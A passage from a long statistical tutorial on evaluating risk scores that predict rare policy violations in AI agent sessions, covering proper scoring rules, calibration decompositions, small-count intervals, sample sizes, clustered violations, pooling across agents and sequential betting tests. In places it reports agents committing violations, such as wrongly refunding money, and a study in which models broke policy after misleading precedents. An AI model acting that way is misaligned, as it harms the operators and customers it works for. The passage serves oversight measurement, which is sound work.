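| 0.05% | 26.3 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 27.7 | 16% |
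| 1% | 84.1 | −30% |

With a very low floor, the three violations account for most of the penalty. With a high floor, each of the 6,997 clean sessions adds a penalty about equal to the floor, and a floor of 1% also raises the scores of sessions rated 0.2%. Any floor creates ties, so the score can no longer rank sessions that were originally below it.

The developer should fix the minimum probability the score can report before seeing the test outcomes, and apply the same minimum in live use. Otherwise the test evaluates a different score from the one the operator sees. The minimum should also reflect how much data went into the score. A developer who built the score from 10,000 sessions has little basis for claiming a risk of one in a million.

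### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A poor penalty can mean that the probabilities are on the wrong scale or that the score can't rank sessions. We can separate these with the algebra from the proof for the Brier score. In a group of $n_b$ sessions with the forecast $s_b$ and an observed violation rate $\bar o_b$, the average Brier penalty is $(s_b - \bar o_b)^2 + \bar o_b(1-\bar o_b)$. Write $r$ for the overall violation rate. Averaged over all sessions, the second term is less than $r(1-r)$ by exactly the variance of the group rates around $r$. Therefore

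$$\overline{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b(s_b-\bar o_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b(\bar o_b-r)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{r(1-r)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Our score's Brier score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.0000031 − 0.0000321 + 0.001996 = 0.001967. The uncertainty term is the Brier score of always predicting the base rate, so the skill is discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. About 90% of the discrimination comes from the 200 sessions that scored 5%.

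Multiplying the score by ten leaves its discrimination at 0.0000321 but raises its miscalibration to 0.0050, so the developer can tell that the scale is wrong and the ranking is intact. Among the solar-flare forecasts, the one from Dublin discriminated better than the Korean one (0.052 against 0.035) but had a worse Brier score (0.193 against 0.184) because its miscalibration was higher (0.034 against 0.007). Someone able to recalibrate the forecasts would probably choose the one from Dublin.

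A score that counts hits and errors at one fixed threshold mixes these two things. *A Free Knob* (Munim, Saiem and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of extreme storms on radar images, where only 0.081% of pixels exceed the threshold. The usual score is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Two separately trained copies of the same model differed by 29.5% on this score. After the researchers rescaled each model's output without changing the order of its pixels, the difference was 5.3% in the other direction.

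The formula above is the binned version of the decomposition. It is exact when all sessions in a bin have the same score. With continuous scores, the analyst must group scores into bins and replace each score with its bin's average, so the three terms no longer add up exactly. Narrow bins also make noise look like discrimination. With one session per bin, even a random score appears to discriminate perfectly.

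CORP, the method that draws reliability diagrams without hand-picked bins, also decomposes the average penalty. Dimitriadis and colleagues replace each score with its rate from the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm and compute the average penalty again. Miscalibration is the drop in penalty from the original scores to the recalibrated ones, and discrimination is the drop from the constant forecast to the recalibrated scores. The terms always add up exactly and are never negative. If the observed rates never fall as the score rises, as in our example, CORP and the binned formula give the same result for the Brier score. If the rates do fall, CORP merges the groups where this happens, so differences in the wrong direction don't count as discrimination.

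CORP also works for any proper scoring rule. For the log score in our example, it gives 0.00009 − 0.00252 + 0.01443 = 0.01200.

Chance still affects these results because CORP fits the rates to the same sessions it scores. In our example, the Brier miscalibration is the average squared gap from the previous section, which was no larger than chance would produce.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes another loss, which none of these terms shows. When a model reduces all its information about a case to one number, some of that information disappears. In the earlier example, the violations among the sessions that scored 0.2% all involved payments, but a reliability diagram shows nothing wrong. If that pattern is real, scoring the payment sessions in that group at 0.8% and the rest close to 0% would raise the log skill from 16.8% to about 21%.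 Recalibrating the existing score can't produce this gain, because both kinds of session have the same score.

### Scoring only the sessions that went wrong

After an incident, people look up the session's risk score and ask why it was so low. Judging scores only by sessions with incidents rewards exaggerating the risk. The next table shows the Brier score for the 20 violating sessions alone and for all 10,000 sessions.

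| Forecast | Violating sessions only | All sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The four-value score | 0.955 | 0.00197 |
| The four-value score times ten | 0.643 | 0.00698 |
| 0.2% for every session | 0.996 | 0.00200 |
| 100% for every session | 0 | 0.998 |

A forecaster who always predicts a violation gets a perfect score if only the sessions with violations are scored. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this problem with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One forecaster knew everything that could be known about each outcome in advance, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Across all outcomes, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. When Lerch and colleagues scored only the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist scored better.

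Honest forecasters can face serious consequences when an unlikely event happens. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. According to Serafini and colleagues, estimates from the days before the earthquake put the local probability of such an event at around 0.1%. One earthquake can't show that this estimate was wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after disasters gain by predicting disasters, because nobody checks their forecasts when no disaster happens.

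The same problem has affected comparisons of weather models. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with HRES, a European model that simulates the physics of the atmosphere. HRES generally did best when they scored only cases of record heat, cold or wind. But it predicted 1.52 times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of those predictions were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted 0.38 times as many as occurred, and 29% of its predictions were false alarms. When the penalty also counted false alarms, the AI models did better than HRES at longer lead times. The decomposition showed that the models had similar discrimination and that most of the difference in their scores was due to miscalibration.

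Lerch and colleagues point out that a calibrated forecast stays calibrated in a subset of sessions selected by forecast instead of outcome. An operator can therefore test the score on only the sessions with a score of 1% or more.

### Giving violations more weight

Developers often give the rare class extra weight in training, so that the model doesn't ignore it. If each violation counts $w$ times, the expected Brier and log penalties are both lowest at

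$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

If the scoring rule weights violations $w$ times as heavily as clean sessions, the best forecast has $w$ times the true odds. Giving 20 violations the same total weight as 9,980 clean sessions requires a $w$ of 499, which moves the best forecast for each session far from its true probability.

| True probability | Best forecast with balanced classes |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 20% |
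| 0.2% | 50% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 96% |

If our score's four values were the true probabilities, the weighted forecasts would predict about 3,260 violations instead of 25.5, but the AUROC wouldn't change. Using these weights to train a model that only has to rank sessions can be reasonable, but its outputs aren't probabilities until someone converts them back. An evaluation with the same weights would favour the exaggerated forecasts over the corrected ones.

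### Weighting thresholds instead

Operators have good reasons to care more about some parts of the probability scale than others. They can reflect this in the scoring rule and keep it proper by weighting decision thresholds instead of outcomes.

Suppose an operator steps in whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The elementary score at $\theta$ gives a penalty of $2\theta$ for a false alarm, $2(1-\theta)$ for a missed violation, and zero otherwise. If the true probability is $p$, the expected penalty is $2\theta(1-p)$ for stepping in and $2(1-\theta)p$ for not stepping in. Stepping in has the lower expected penalty exactly when $p$ is above $\theta$, so forecasting the true probability always minimizes the expected penalty.

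Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these elementary scores. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0% to 100% equally. The log score weights each threshold $\theta$ in proportion to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so thresholds from 0.1% to 1% together count about as much as those from 1% to 10%.

A Murphy diagram plots the average elementary score against the threshold, and the area under the curve is the Brier score. These are some points on the curves for our example, with the scores multiplied by 10,000 to give totals for all sessions.

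| Threshold | The four-value score | 0.2% for every session | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.5% | 23.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| 2% | 31.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 4.5% | 40.2 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| 10% | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

At thresholds above 5%, none of the three forecasts would make the operator step in, so their curves are identical. These thresholds contribute 92% of our score's Brier penalty, which is why its Brier skill is so small.

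If one forecast's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, that forecast is at least as good under every proper scoring rule and for every operator who acts on a threshold. Our score beats the constant forecast at most low thresholds but does worse at thresholds between 4% and 5%. The sessions with a score of 5% had a violation rate of only 4%, so an operator with a threshold of 4.5% would step in when it wasn't worth it. This result is based on only eight violations and could easily be due to chance. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), which introduced these diagrams, suggests plotting the difference between the curves when comparing two forecasts.

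A threshold-weighted score adds up the elementary scores over the thresholds that matter. If we count only thresholds up to 5%, the totals are 1.62 for our risk score and 1.91 for the constant forecast, so the skill rises from 1.4% to 15%. The total is still proper because it is a sum of proper scores, but it isn't strictly proper, because forecasts of 6% and 60% get the same penalty. The operator should choose the range before seeing the outcomes, because choosing it afterward would let them pick a range that favors one forecast.

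The same approach works for forecasts of the size of a harm, such as how much money an agent will wrongly refund. The forecast gives a probability for every possible amount, and the analyst adds up the Brier scores for "more than $100", "more than $200" and so on, giving more weight to the large amounts. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a score of this kind ranked the well-informed forecaster first again, with 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. In *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*, Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) compare this kind of score with a proper alternative that considers only the predicted severity of events that occurred. They recommend weighting by threshold, partly because the alternative ignores how likely the forecaster thought the event was.

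Proper scoring rules can differ in how heavily they penalise different mistakes. The threshold-weighted squared error that Biegert and colleagues used penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold. They warn that this score may not suit users for whom a miss is worse than a false alarm.

### Comparing two scores on the same sessions

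Sometimes an analyst has only counts for each group, with $o_b$ violations in $n_b$ sessions and a predicted rate of $s_b$. The binomial log-likelihood is then

$$\ln L = \sum_b \left[\ln\binom{n_b}{o_b} + o_b \ln s_b + (n_b-o_b)\ln(1-s_b)\right]$$

OpenAI uses this formula to assess forecasts of violation rates in production. The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, so it cancels when we compare two forecasts for the same groups. The rest, which is the total log score with the sign reversed, is −120.0 for our risk score and −144.3 for the constant forecast. The difference of 24.3 means the observed outcomes were about 35 billion times as probable under our risk score as under the constant forecast.

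A few sessions account for most of that number, so it is less conclusive than it sounds. Each violation in the 5% group multiplies the ratio by 25, because 5% is 25 times 0.2%. To see how much the result could vary, we take the difference between the two penalties for each session, add up the differences, and estimate the total's standard error from their spread across sessions.

| Rule | Total penalty, our score minus constant | Standard error | Ratio |
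|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.29 | 0.27 | −1.1 |
| Log | −24.3 | 10.1 | −2.4 |

The Brier difference is barely larger than its standard error, while the log difference is fairly good evidence that our score is better. The last column gives the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which economists use to compare forecasts. The simple version used here, like the consistency bands, assumes that sessions are independent.

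Because both forecasts are scored on the same sessions, the difference between their Brier totals has a standard error of 0.27. If we treated the totals as coming from separate sets of sessions, it would be 6.2. Pairing helps this much because most of the random variation comes from how many violations happen to occur, which affects both forecasts almost equally.

The remaining variance depends on where the violations fall. The eight in the 5% group account for 81% of the variance of the log difference, while the 9,980 clean sessions together account for less than 1%. Relabeling one of those eight as clean would shrink the log difference by 3.3, a third of a standard error. With four violations in the group instead of eight, our risk score would have had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.2%. Even if the group's true risk were exactly 5%, it would have four or fewer violations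 about 3% of the time. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that, in a small sample, a good forecast can by chance score worse than the uncertainty term $r(1-r)$.

Weighting a scoring rule toward rare outcomes can make a comparison less sensitive. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests in which only about five observations fell in the range of interest. When that range was far in the tail, the ordinary log score detected the better forecast much more often than the weighted scores did. They explain this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which, when one of two fully specified forecasts is true, no test with the same false-positive rate is more powerful than one based on the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is the difference in log scores. An analyst with few violations should therefore use the ordinary log score to decide whether one risk score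 is better than another, and a Murphy diagram to see at which thresholds.

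## How much a handful of violations can show

All the results for the invented score come from 10,000 sessions with 20 violations. Another 10,000 sessions from the same agent could easily contain 14 or 27 violations. So we need to know which violation rates are compatible with a small count, and how many sessions it takes to narrow the range.

### Intervals around a small count

The textbook 95% interval is the count plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the lowest group, which had 3 violations, it runs from −0.4 to 6.4, but a count can't be negative. Three other intervals work better.

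The Clopper–Pearson interval is also called the exact interval. If $x$ of $n$ sessions contain a violation, its limits solve

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of violations in $n$ independent sessions. In the 5% group, 8 of 200 sessions contain a violation. With a true rate of 1.7% there would be only a 2.5% chance of 8 or more, and with a true rate of 7.7% only a 2.5% chance of 8 or fewer, so the interval runs from 1.7% to 7.7%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be somewhat wide.

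The Wilson interval contains every rate $p$ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from $p$ instead of from the data. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Its prior counts as half a violation and half a clean session, so after $x$ violations in $n$ sessions the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta$(x+\tfrac12,\, n-x+\tfrac12)$ distribution. Both intervals cover the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some rates.

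| Score | Violations | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3 of 7,000 | 0.009% to 0.125% | 0.015% to 0.126% | 0.012% to 0.114% |
| 0.2% | 4 of 2,000 | 0.055% to 0.51% | 0.078% to 0.51% | 0.068% to 0.47% |
| 1% | 5 of 800 | 0.20% to 1.45% | 0.27% to 1.45% | 0.24% to 1.36% |
| 5% | 8 of 200 | 1.7% to 7.7% | 2.0% to 7.7% | 1.9% to 7.4% |
| All sessions | 20 of 10,000 | 0.12% to 0.31% | 0.13% to 0.31% | 0.13% to 0.30% |

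The choice of interval matters much less than the number of violations. In the lowest group, the upper limit is more than ten times the lower one, even with 7,000 sessions. An operator who wants to claim that an agent is safe should use Clopper–Pearson, because its guarantee holds for every true rate. None of the three intervals accounts for grading mistakes.

For rare events, we can ignore the number of sessions and treat the count as a Poisson variable. The exact 95% interval for 20 events is 12.2 to 30.9. The score predicted 25.5 violations, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.78, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.21. The interval includes 1, so the data do not reject calibration on average. But it also includes 0.5, so the data don't rule out that the score predicts twice as many violations as it should.

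### When there are no violations

Suppose that $n$ sessions contain no violations. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. We can rule out any rate that makes it less than 5%, so the largest remaining rate solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which gave the earlier 0.3% limit for an empty bin of 1,000 sessions. An operator would need 30,000 clean sessions in a row to claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.01%. For a limit of 5%, the exact formula gives 59 clean sessions, a minimum that also matters for setting alarm thresholds. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper end, so the 3 becomes 3.7.

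The same number limits what a record with no violations can show about a score. Zero violations are significant evidence that a score is too high only if the score predicted at least 3.7 violations. The lowest group in our example had 3.5 predicted violations, so no outcome could have shown that its score of 0.05% was too high.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, fails when no session contains a violation. Every resample is then also free of violations, so the interval has no width, like the confidence bands around a reliability curve at 0%. Tian and colleagues warn that their bootstrap bound is too optimistic for the same reason when one arm of the experiment has no violations. The bootstrap is still inaccurate with only a few violations. With three, it gives an interval of 0 to 7 for the expected number of violations, while the exact interval is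 0.6 to 8.8.

### How many sessions a test needs

With $k$ violations, the logarithm of the estimated rate has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. To know the rate within a factor of $f$, with 95% confidence, we need

$$k = \left(\frac{1.96}{\ln f}\right)^2$$

| Precision | Violations needed | Sessions at a rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 23 | 11,700 |
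| Within a factor of 1.2 | 116 | 58,000 |
| Within a factor of 1.1 | 423 | 211,000 |

These numbers are slightly optimistic. For both ends of the exact interval to be within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate, we need 29 violations, which is the average number in 14,500 sessions. A test of that size could still produce fewer. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, suggest planning for a high probability, which they call assurance, of reaching the target. A 90% chance of at least 29 violations needs about 18,000 sessions.

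Distinguishing a correct score from one that is twice as high as it should be takes about 25 predicted violations. The chance of seeing 15 or fewer violations is then less than 2.5% if the score is correct and about 80% if it is twice too high. With an average score of 0.2%, reaching 25 predicted violations takes about 12,400 sessions. A score that is half what it should be is easier to detect because the extra violations provide more evidence, so 5,700 sessions are enough.

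These figures apply to the overall average. To test the 0.05% group alone, we would need about 50,000 sessions with that score. For the 5% group, we would need only about 500, but our example has 200. With that many, we would detect a score that was twice the true rate only about a quarter of the time.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem in more detail. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset. Much like Van Calster and colleagues, they recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions are spread. They choose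 a maximum width for the 95% interval of each performance measure, calculate the sample size each width requires, and take the largest. The measures are the observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration slope, the AUROC, and net benefit, which measures how useful the model is for decisions at a given threshold.

Their worked example is a model that predicts which patients admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate, which 43% do. The slope needed the largest sample, 949 patients with 408 events. The formula for the ratio is

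$$SE\left(\ln \frac{O}{E}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\phi}{N\phi}}$$

where $\phi$ is the event rate and $N\phi$ is the expected number of events. For rare events, the standard error is again about one over the square root of the number of events. The next table applies the method to our four-value score, assuming that it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.84.

| Measure | Width of the 95% interval | Events, COVID-19 model | Violations, four-value score | Sessions, four-value score |
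|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected | 0.22 | 182 | 317 | 124,000 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 408 | 64 | 25,000 |
| AUROC | 0.1 | 149 | 61 | 24,000 |

The slope is much easier to estimate for our score than for the COVID-19 model because our scores are more widely spread, differing by a factor of 100. The overall level is harder to estimate. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, which plans a future risk model for ovarian cancer surgery, reports that at a death rate of 2%, it would take 18,839 patients to get an interval of width 0.2 for the ratio of observed to expected deaths. At a violation rate of 0.2%, the same width would take about 190,000 sessions.

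An operator may not need that much precision. An interval of width 0.22 allows an error of about 5 percentage points in the overall risk for the COVID-19 model, but only 0.02 points when the rate is 0.2%. Knowing the rate within a factor of 1.5 is enough for many decisions. In the case study by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, judging whether the model was worth using required a considerably smaller sample than measuring its calibration precisely.

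Riley and colleagues also recommend simulating 100 or 200 tests of the planned size and drawing all the calibration curves on one plot. They did this for the COVID-19 model with only 100 patients per test. Although the simulated model was perfectly calibrated, the observed risk for patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from 0% to about 30%. In *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021), Snell, Archer and colleagues found simulation more reliable than rules of thumb. Simulation is especially useful for rare violations, because the formulas rely on approximations that become inaccurate at low counts.

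### The standard calibration tests

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test is still the most popular test of calibration for yes-or-no events, according to *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022). It sorts the sessions into groups by score and adds up the squared gaps between the observed number $O_g$ and the expected number $E_g$:

$$H = \sum_g \frac{(O_g - E_g)^2}{E_g(1 - E_g/n_g)}$$

If the score was built on other data, the analyst compares $H$ with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom per group. For our four groups, $H$ is 1.63 and the p-value is 0.80.

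The Hosmer–Lemeshow test has little power in our example. If the score were twice the true risk in every group, the test would detect the error about 37% of the time. Comparing the total number of violations with the predicted total would detect it 79% of the time. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test doesn't use the direction of each gap, so four small gaps in the same direction count no more than four of the same size in mixed directions.

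The test can also reject good scores too often. Suppose there are four groups of 1,000 sessions, and every session has a score of 0.005%, so the score predicts 0.05 violations per group. A single violation in any group makes $H$ about 18, and the chi-square table gives a p-value of 0.001. But even if the score is exactly right, there is an 18% chance of at least one violation, so a test that should reject a correct score 5% of the time rejects this one 18% of the time.

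The chi-square table is wrong because it assumes the counts are roughly normally distributed. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, describes the same failure when nearly every case has its own combination of inputs, even if the event is common. He compares about 30 tests and recommends using several of the more powerful ones together with a calibration plot.

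Spiegelhalter's test doesn't need groups. With $s_i$ for a session's score and $y_i$ for its outcome, it is

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - s_i)(1-2s_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2s_i)^2 s_i(1-s_i)}}$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 counts as significant. Our score gets −1.10, a p-value of 0.27. When all scores are low, $1-2s_i$ is close to 1, so the test does little more than compare the total number of violations with the prediction. If the four groups had 11, 6, 5 and 3 violations instead of 3, 4, 5 and 8, the score would be badly wrong at both ends, but $Z$ would be only 0.05. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test would catch this easily, with a p-value of 0.0001.

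Simulation fixes the error rates of either test. As Dimitriadis and colleagues do for their consistency bands, we simulate outcomes as if every score were right, but we then calculate the test statistic for each simulation. If it is at least as extreme as in the real data in $b$ of $B$ simulations, the p-value is

$$\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

If the score is right and the sessions are independent, a simulated p-value falls below 5% at most 5% of the time, however rare violations are. In the example with four groups of 1,000 sessions, simulation would give a p-value of about 0.18 instead of 0.001. The method works for any statistic, including the log score, but the analyst has to choose the statistic before seeing the outcomes. Simulation also doesn't add power, so a test with three predicted violations is still weak.

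### Violations that come together

The calculations so far assume that sessions are independent, but often they aren't. An operator may run the same task many times, or one broken tool may cause a dozen violations in an afternoon.

Suppose that our 10,000 sessions are 20 runs each of 500 tasks, and that 1% of tasks have a 20% risk of a violation per run while the rest have none. We still expect 20 violations, but they come from about five tasks. Another sample of 500 tasks might include two risky tasks or nine, so the total varies much more than it would with independent sessions. The design effect shows by how much the variance grows:

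$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per task, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. In this example $\rho$ is 0.2 and $D$ is about 4.8, so the 20 violations carry about as much information as four independent ones. The interval for the violation rate widens from 0.12%–0.31% to roughly 0.05%–0.5%. Running 10,000 different tasks once each would avoid the problem.

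In their experiment with misleading precedents, Tian and colleagues ran Gemma-4-E4B 1,536 times after a precedent and found 58 violations, a rate of 3.8%. If the runs were independent, the exact confidence interval would be 2.9% to 4.9%. But the runs came from only 48 generated queues of requests, with 32 runs each. Allowing for this widens the interval to 0.9% to 7.4%. That implies a design effect of about 12, so the 58 violations provide about as much information as five independent ones.

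The analysis also used a permutation test, which takes the difference in violations between the two versions of each queue, flips the sign of each difference at random, and checks how often the total is at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. When all the violations are in the same version, the p-value depends only on the number of queues that have any. With $m$ such queues it is $2/2^m$. For Gemma's 58 violations, the p-value was 0.058, which fits about five queues. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, had only 17 violations but a p-value of 0.0009, which fits eleven. The 17 violations are much better evidence of an effect than the 58 because they appear to be spread over more queues.

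The interval for Gemma comes from cluster resampling. The analyst draws whole tasks rather than single sessions, with replacement, keeps all the sessions of each task, and recalculates the statistic. This method needs no estimate of $\rho$, but it does need violations in a reasonable number of tasks, because the bootstrap fails at low counts. With violations in only a few tasks, it is safer to apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to the tasks themselves. If 5 of 500 tasks had a violation, the interval for the share of affected tasks is 0.3% to 2.3%. That share differs from the risk per session, but its interval is reliable.

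The clusters have to be defined by something every session has, such as its task, customer, day or software version. If an analyst instead groups violations by incident after the fact, the sessions without violations don't belong to any cluster.

### Borrowing from other agents

An operator with many agents can use the records of all of them to judge each one. Suppose ten agents have run 1,000 sessions each, with 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 6 violations. Treating the agents as identical gives each an estimated rate of 0.2%, while judging each only by its own record gives two of them an implausible rate of zero.

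Partial pooling gives an answer in between. It assumes that the agents' true rates come from a common distribution, usually a Beta$(a,b)$ distribution, and that each agent's violations are then binomial. The estimate for an agent with $x$ violations in $n$ sessions is

$$\frac{a + x}{a + b + n}$$

The data determine $a$ and $b$. If all ten agents had the same rate, the variance of their counts would be about 2, but the observed variance is 4. A distribution with $a = 2$ and $b = 998$ accounts for the extra variance. Each agent's estimate therefore adds its own record to a starting point equivalent to 2 violations in 1,000 sessions.

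| Agent's record | Own rate | Clopper–Pearson interval | Pooled estimate | 95% range after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% | 0.1% | 0.01% to 0.28% |
| 6 of 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.22% to 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.17% to 0.72% |
| 1 of 100 (new agent) | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.27% | 0.06% to 0.66% |

Combining the agents' records helps most with the new agent. Its one violation in 100 sessions provides very little evidence on its own, but together with the other agents' records it gives a usable estimate.

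Pooling assumes that the operator had no reason, before seeing the records, to expect one agent to be worse than another. If nine agents summarise documents and the tenth makes payments, the estimate for the tenth will be too low. Separate pools for each type of work would help, but each pool would have fewer violations. The ranges in the table also treat $a$ and $b$ as known, although 20 violations are too few to estimate them well. If all ten agents had the same rate, chance alone would spread the counts this widely about 4% of the time. A full Bayesian model would give $a$ and $b$ a distribution, which would widen the ranges.

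### Upper bounds from loans that rarely default

Banks face the same problem with loans to very safe borrowers, who may go years without a default. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) combines data across risk grades, relying only on the order of the grades. Its example has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C, and assumes that A is at least as safe as B, and B at least as safe as C.

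The highest plausible risk for A comes from assuming that all three grades are equally risky. All 800 borrowers then count as one group, and if none of them defaulted, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.37% on A's risk. The bound for B uses the borrowers in B and C, and the bound for C uses only those in C. If there are a few defaults, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound replaces the rule of three.

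| Grade | Upper 95% bound, no defaults | Upper 95% bound, two defaults in B and one in C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37% | 0.97% |
| B | 0.43% | 1.10% |
| C | 0.99% | 1.57% |

With no defaults, grade A's own 100 borrowers would give an upper bound of about 3%, so combining the grades helps a lot. Combining groups would loosen the bound for our four-value score. The bound for the 0.05% group would include all 20 violations and come to 0.29%, while the group's own 7,000 sessions give 0.11%. The method suits a small, safe group when the riskier groups combined with it also have few violations. An operator should decide in advance which bound to use, because picking the lower one after seeing the results weakens the 95% guarantee.

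This method assumes that the grades are in the correct order of risk. If grade A is riskier than C, A's bound can be far too low. An operator who hasn't shown that a score ranks sessions correctly therefore can't use this method to prove that low scores are safe.

The bounds also depend heavily on the assumption that defaults are independent. In a second version of Pluto and Tasche's method, each borrower's risk of default depends partly on a shared factor, such as the state of the economy, with a correlation of 12%. With three defaults, the bound for grade A rises from 0.97% to 3.42%. A software update that reaches every agent on the same day is also a shared factor, and sessions from before the update can't show its effect, however many there are.

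An upper bound is deliberately too high, so it would fail a calibration test if used as a forecast. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling the bounds down to match the average default rate, but they acknowledge that this removes all the caution. The choice of confidence level is also subjective. For grade A with no defaults, the bound is 0.09% at a 50% confidence level and 0.86% at 99.9%. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) avoids this choice by averaging over a Bayesian distribution that starts with all default rates equally likely. It also shows that, for independent defaults, the upper bounds are quantiles of a Bayesian distribution with a slightly more pessimistic starting point.

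### Testing while the sessions come in

Violations arrive slowly, so operators will look at the results before the planned test ends. Ordinary p-values don't account for these early looks. An analyst who tests a perfect score at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will reject it about 19% of the time. But waiting until the end can hide errors. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to check her forecasts after a year. If they are too high for the first six months and too low for the next six, the errors may cancel out, and she will never notice them.

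An operator can test a risk score by betting against its forecasts. The return on a one-dollar bet at the odds the forecast implies is an e-value, a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the forecast is right. The operator starts with one dollar and puts all the proceeds into the next bet each time, so the capital is the product of the returns. If the forecasts are right, the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, which is known as Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check the capital after every session and reject the score at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20 dollars.

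Arnold and colleagues construct their tests for quantities such as temperature. For violations, the simplest bet is a likelihood ratio. Let $s_i$ be the session's score and $q_i$ the probability that the bettor considers more accurate. The return is $q_i/s_i$ if the session contains a violation and $(1-q_i)/(1-s_i)$ if it doesn't. When $s_i$ is right, the expected return is

$$s_i\,\frac{q_i}{s_i} + (1-s_i)\,\frac{1-q_i}{1-s_i} = 1$$

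The bettor can use earlier outcomes to choose $q_i$, but has to choose it before seeing the outcome of session $i$.

Suppose we suspect that the score is twice as high as it should be, and always set $q_i$ to half of it. Each violation then halves the capital, and each clean session increases it slightly. After $E$ predicted and $O$ actual violations, a starting dollar becomes about $e^{E/2}/2^O$. In our example it ends at 33 cents, so the data fit the score better than they fit half the score. If the true risk were half the score and the agent ran 1,000 sessions a week, the capital would typically reach 20 dollars after about eight weeks.

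An operator who doesn't know whether the scores are too high or too low can bet half the money on each, because the average of two e-values is also an e-value. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* uses isotonic regression, the method behind CORP, to construct the bet. In its ideal form, the test has power against essentially every kind of miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues found in simulations that their own e-values were competitive in power with tests that allow only one look at the data.

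Overlapping forecasts need a higher threshold. If an operator gives each agent a daily score for its risk over the next seven days, one violation can count in several forecasts. For forecasts made $k$ steps ahead, the test in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) rejects calibration only when the capital reaches $e \ln(k)/\alpha$, where $e \approx 2.718$. With $k = 7$ and a 5% level, the threshold is 106 dollars instead of 20.

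Bursts of violations can also end the test early. If one broken tool causes five violations in a row, a bet that the risk is twice the score grows about 32-fold and may immediately pass 20 dollars. This fairly rejects the claim that each score was right given everything that happened before it, but it may be weak evidence about the score's accuracy in an ordinary week. An operator who cares about ordinary weeks can place one bet per task or per day instead of one per session.

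## When violations are rarer in use than in the test

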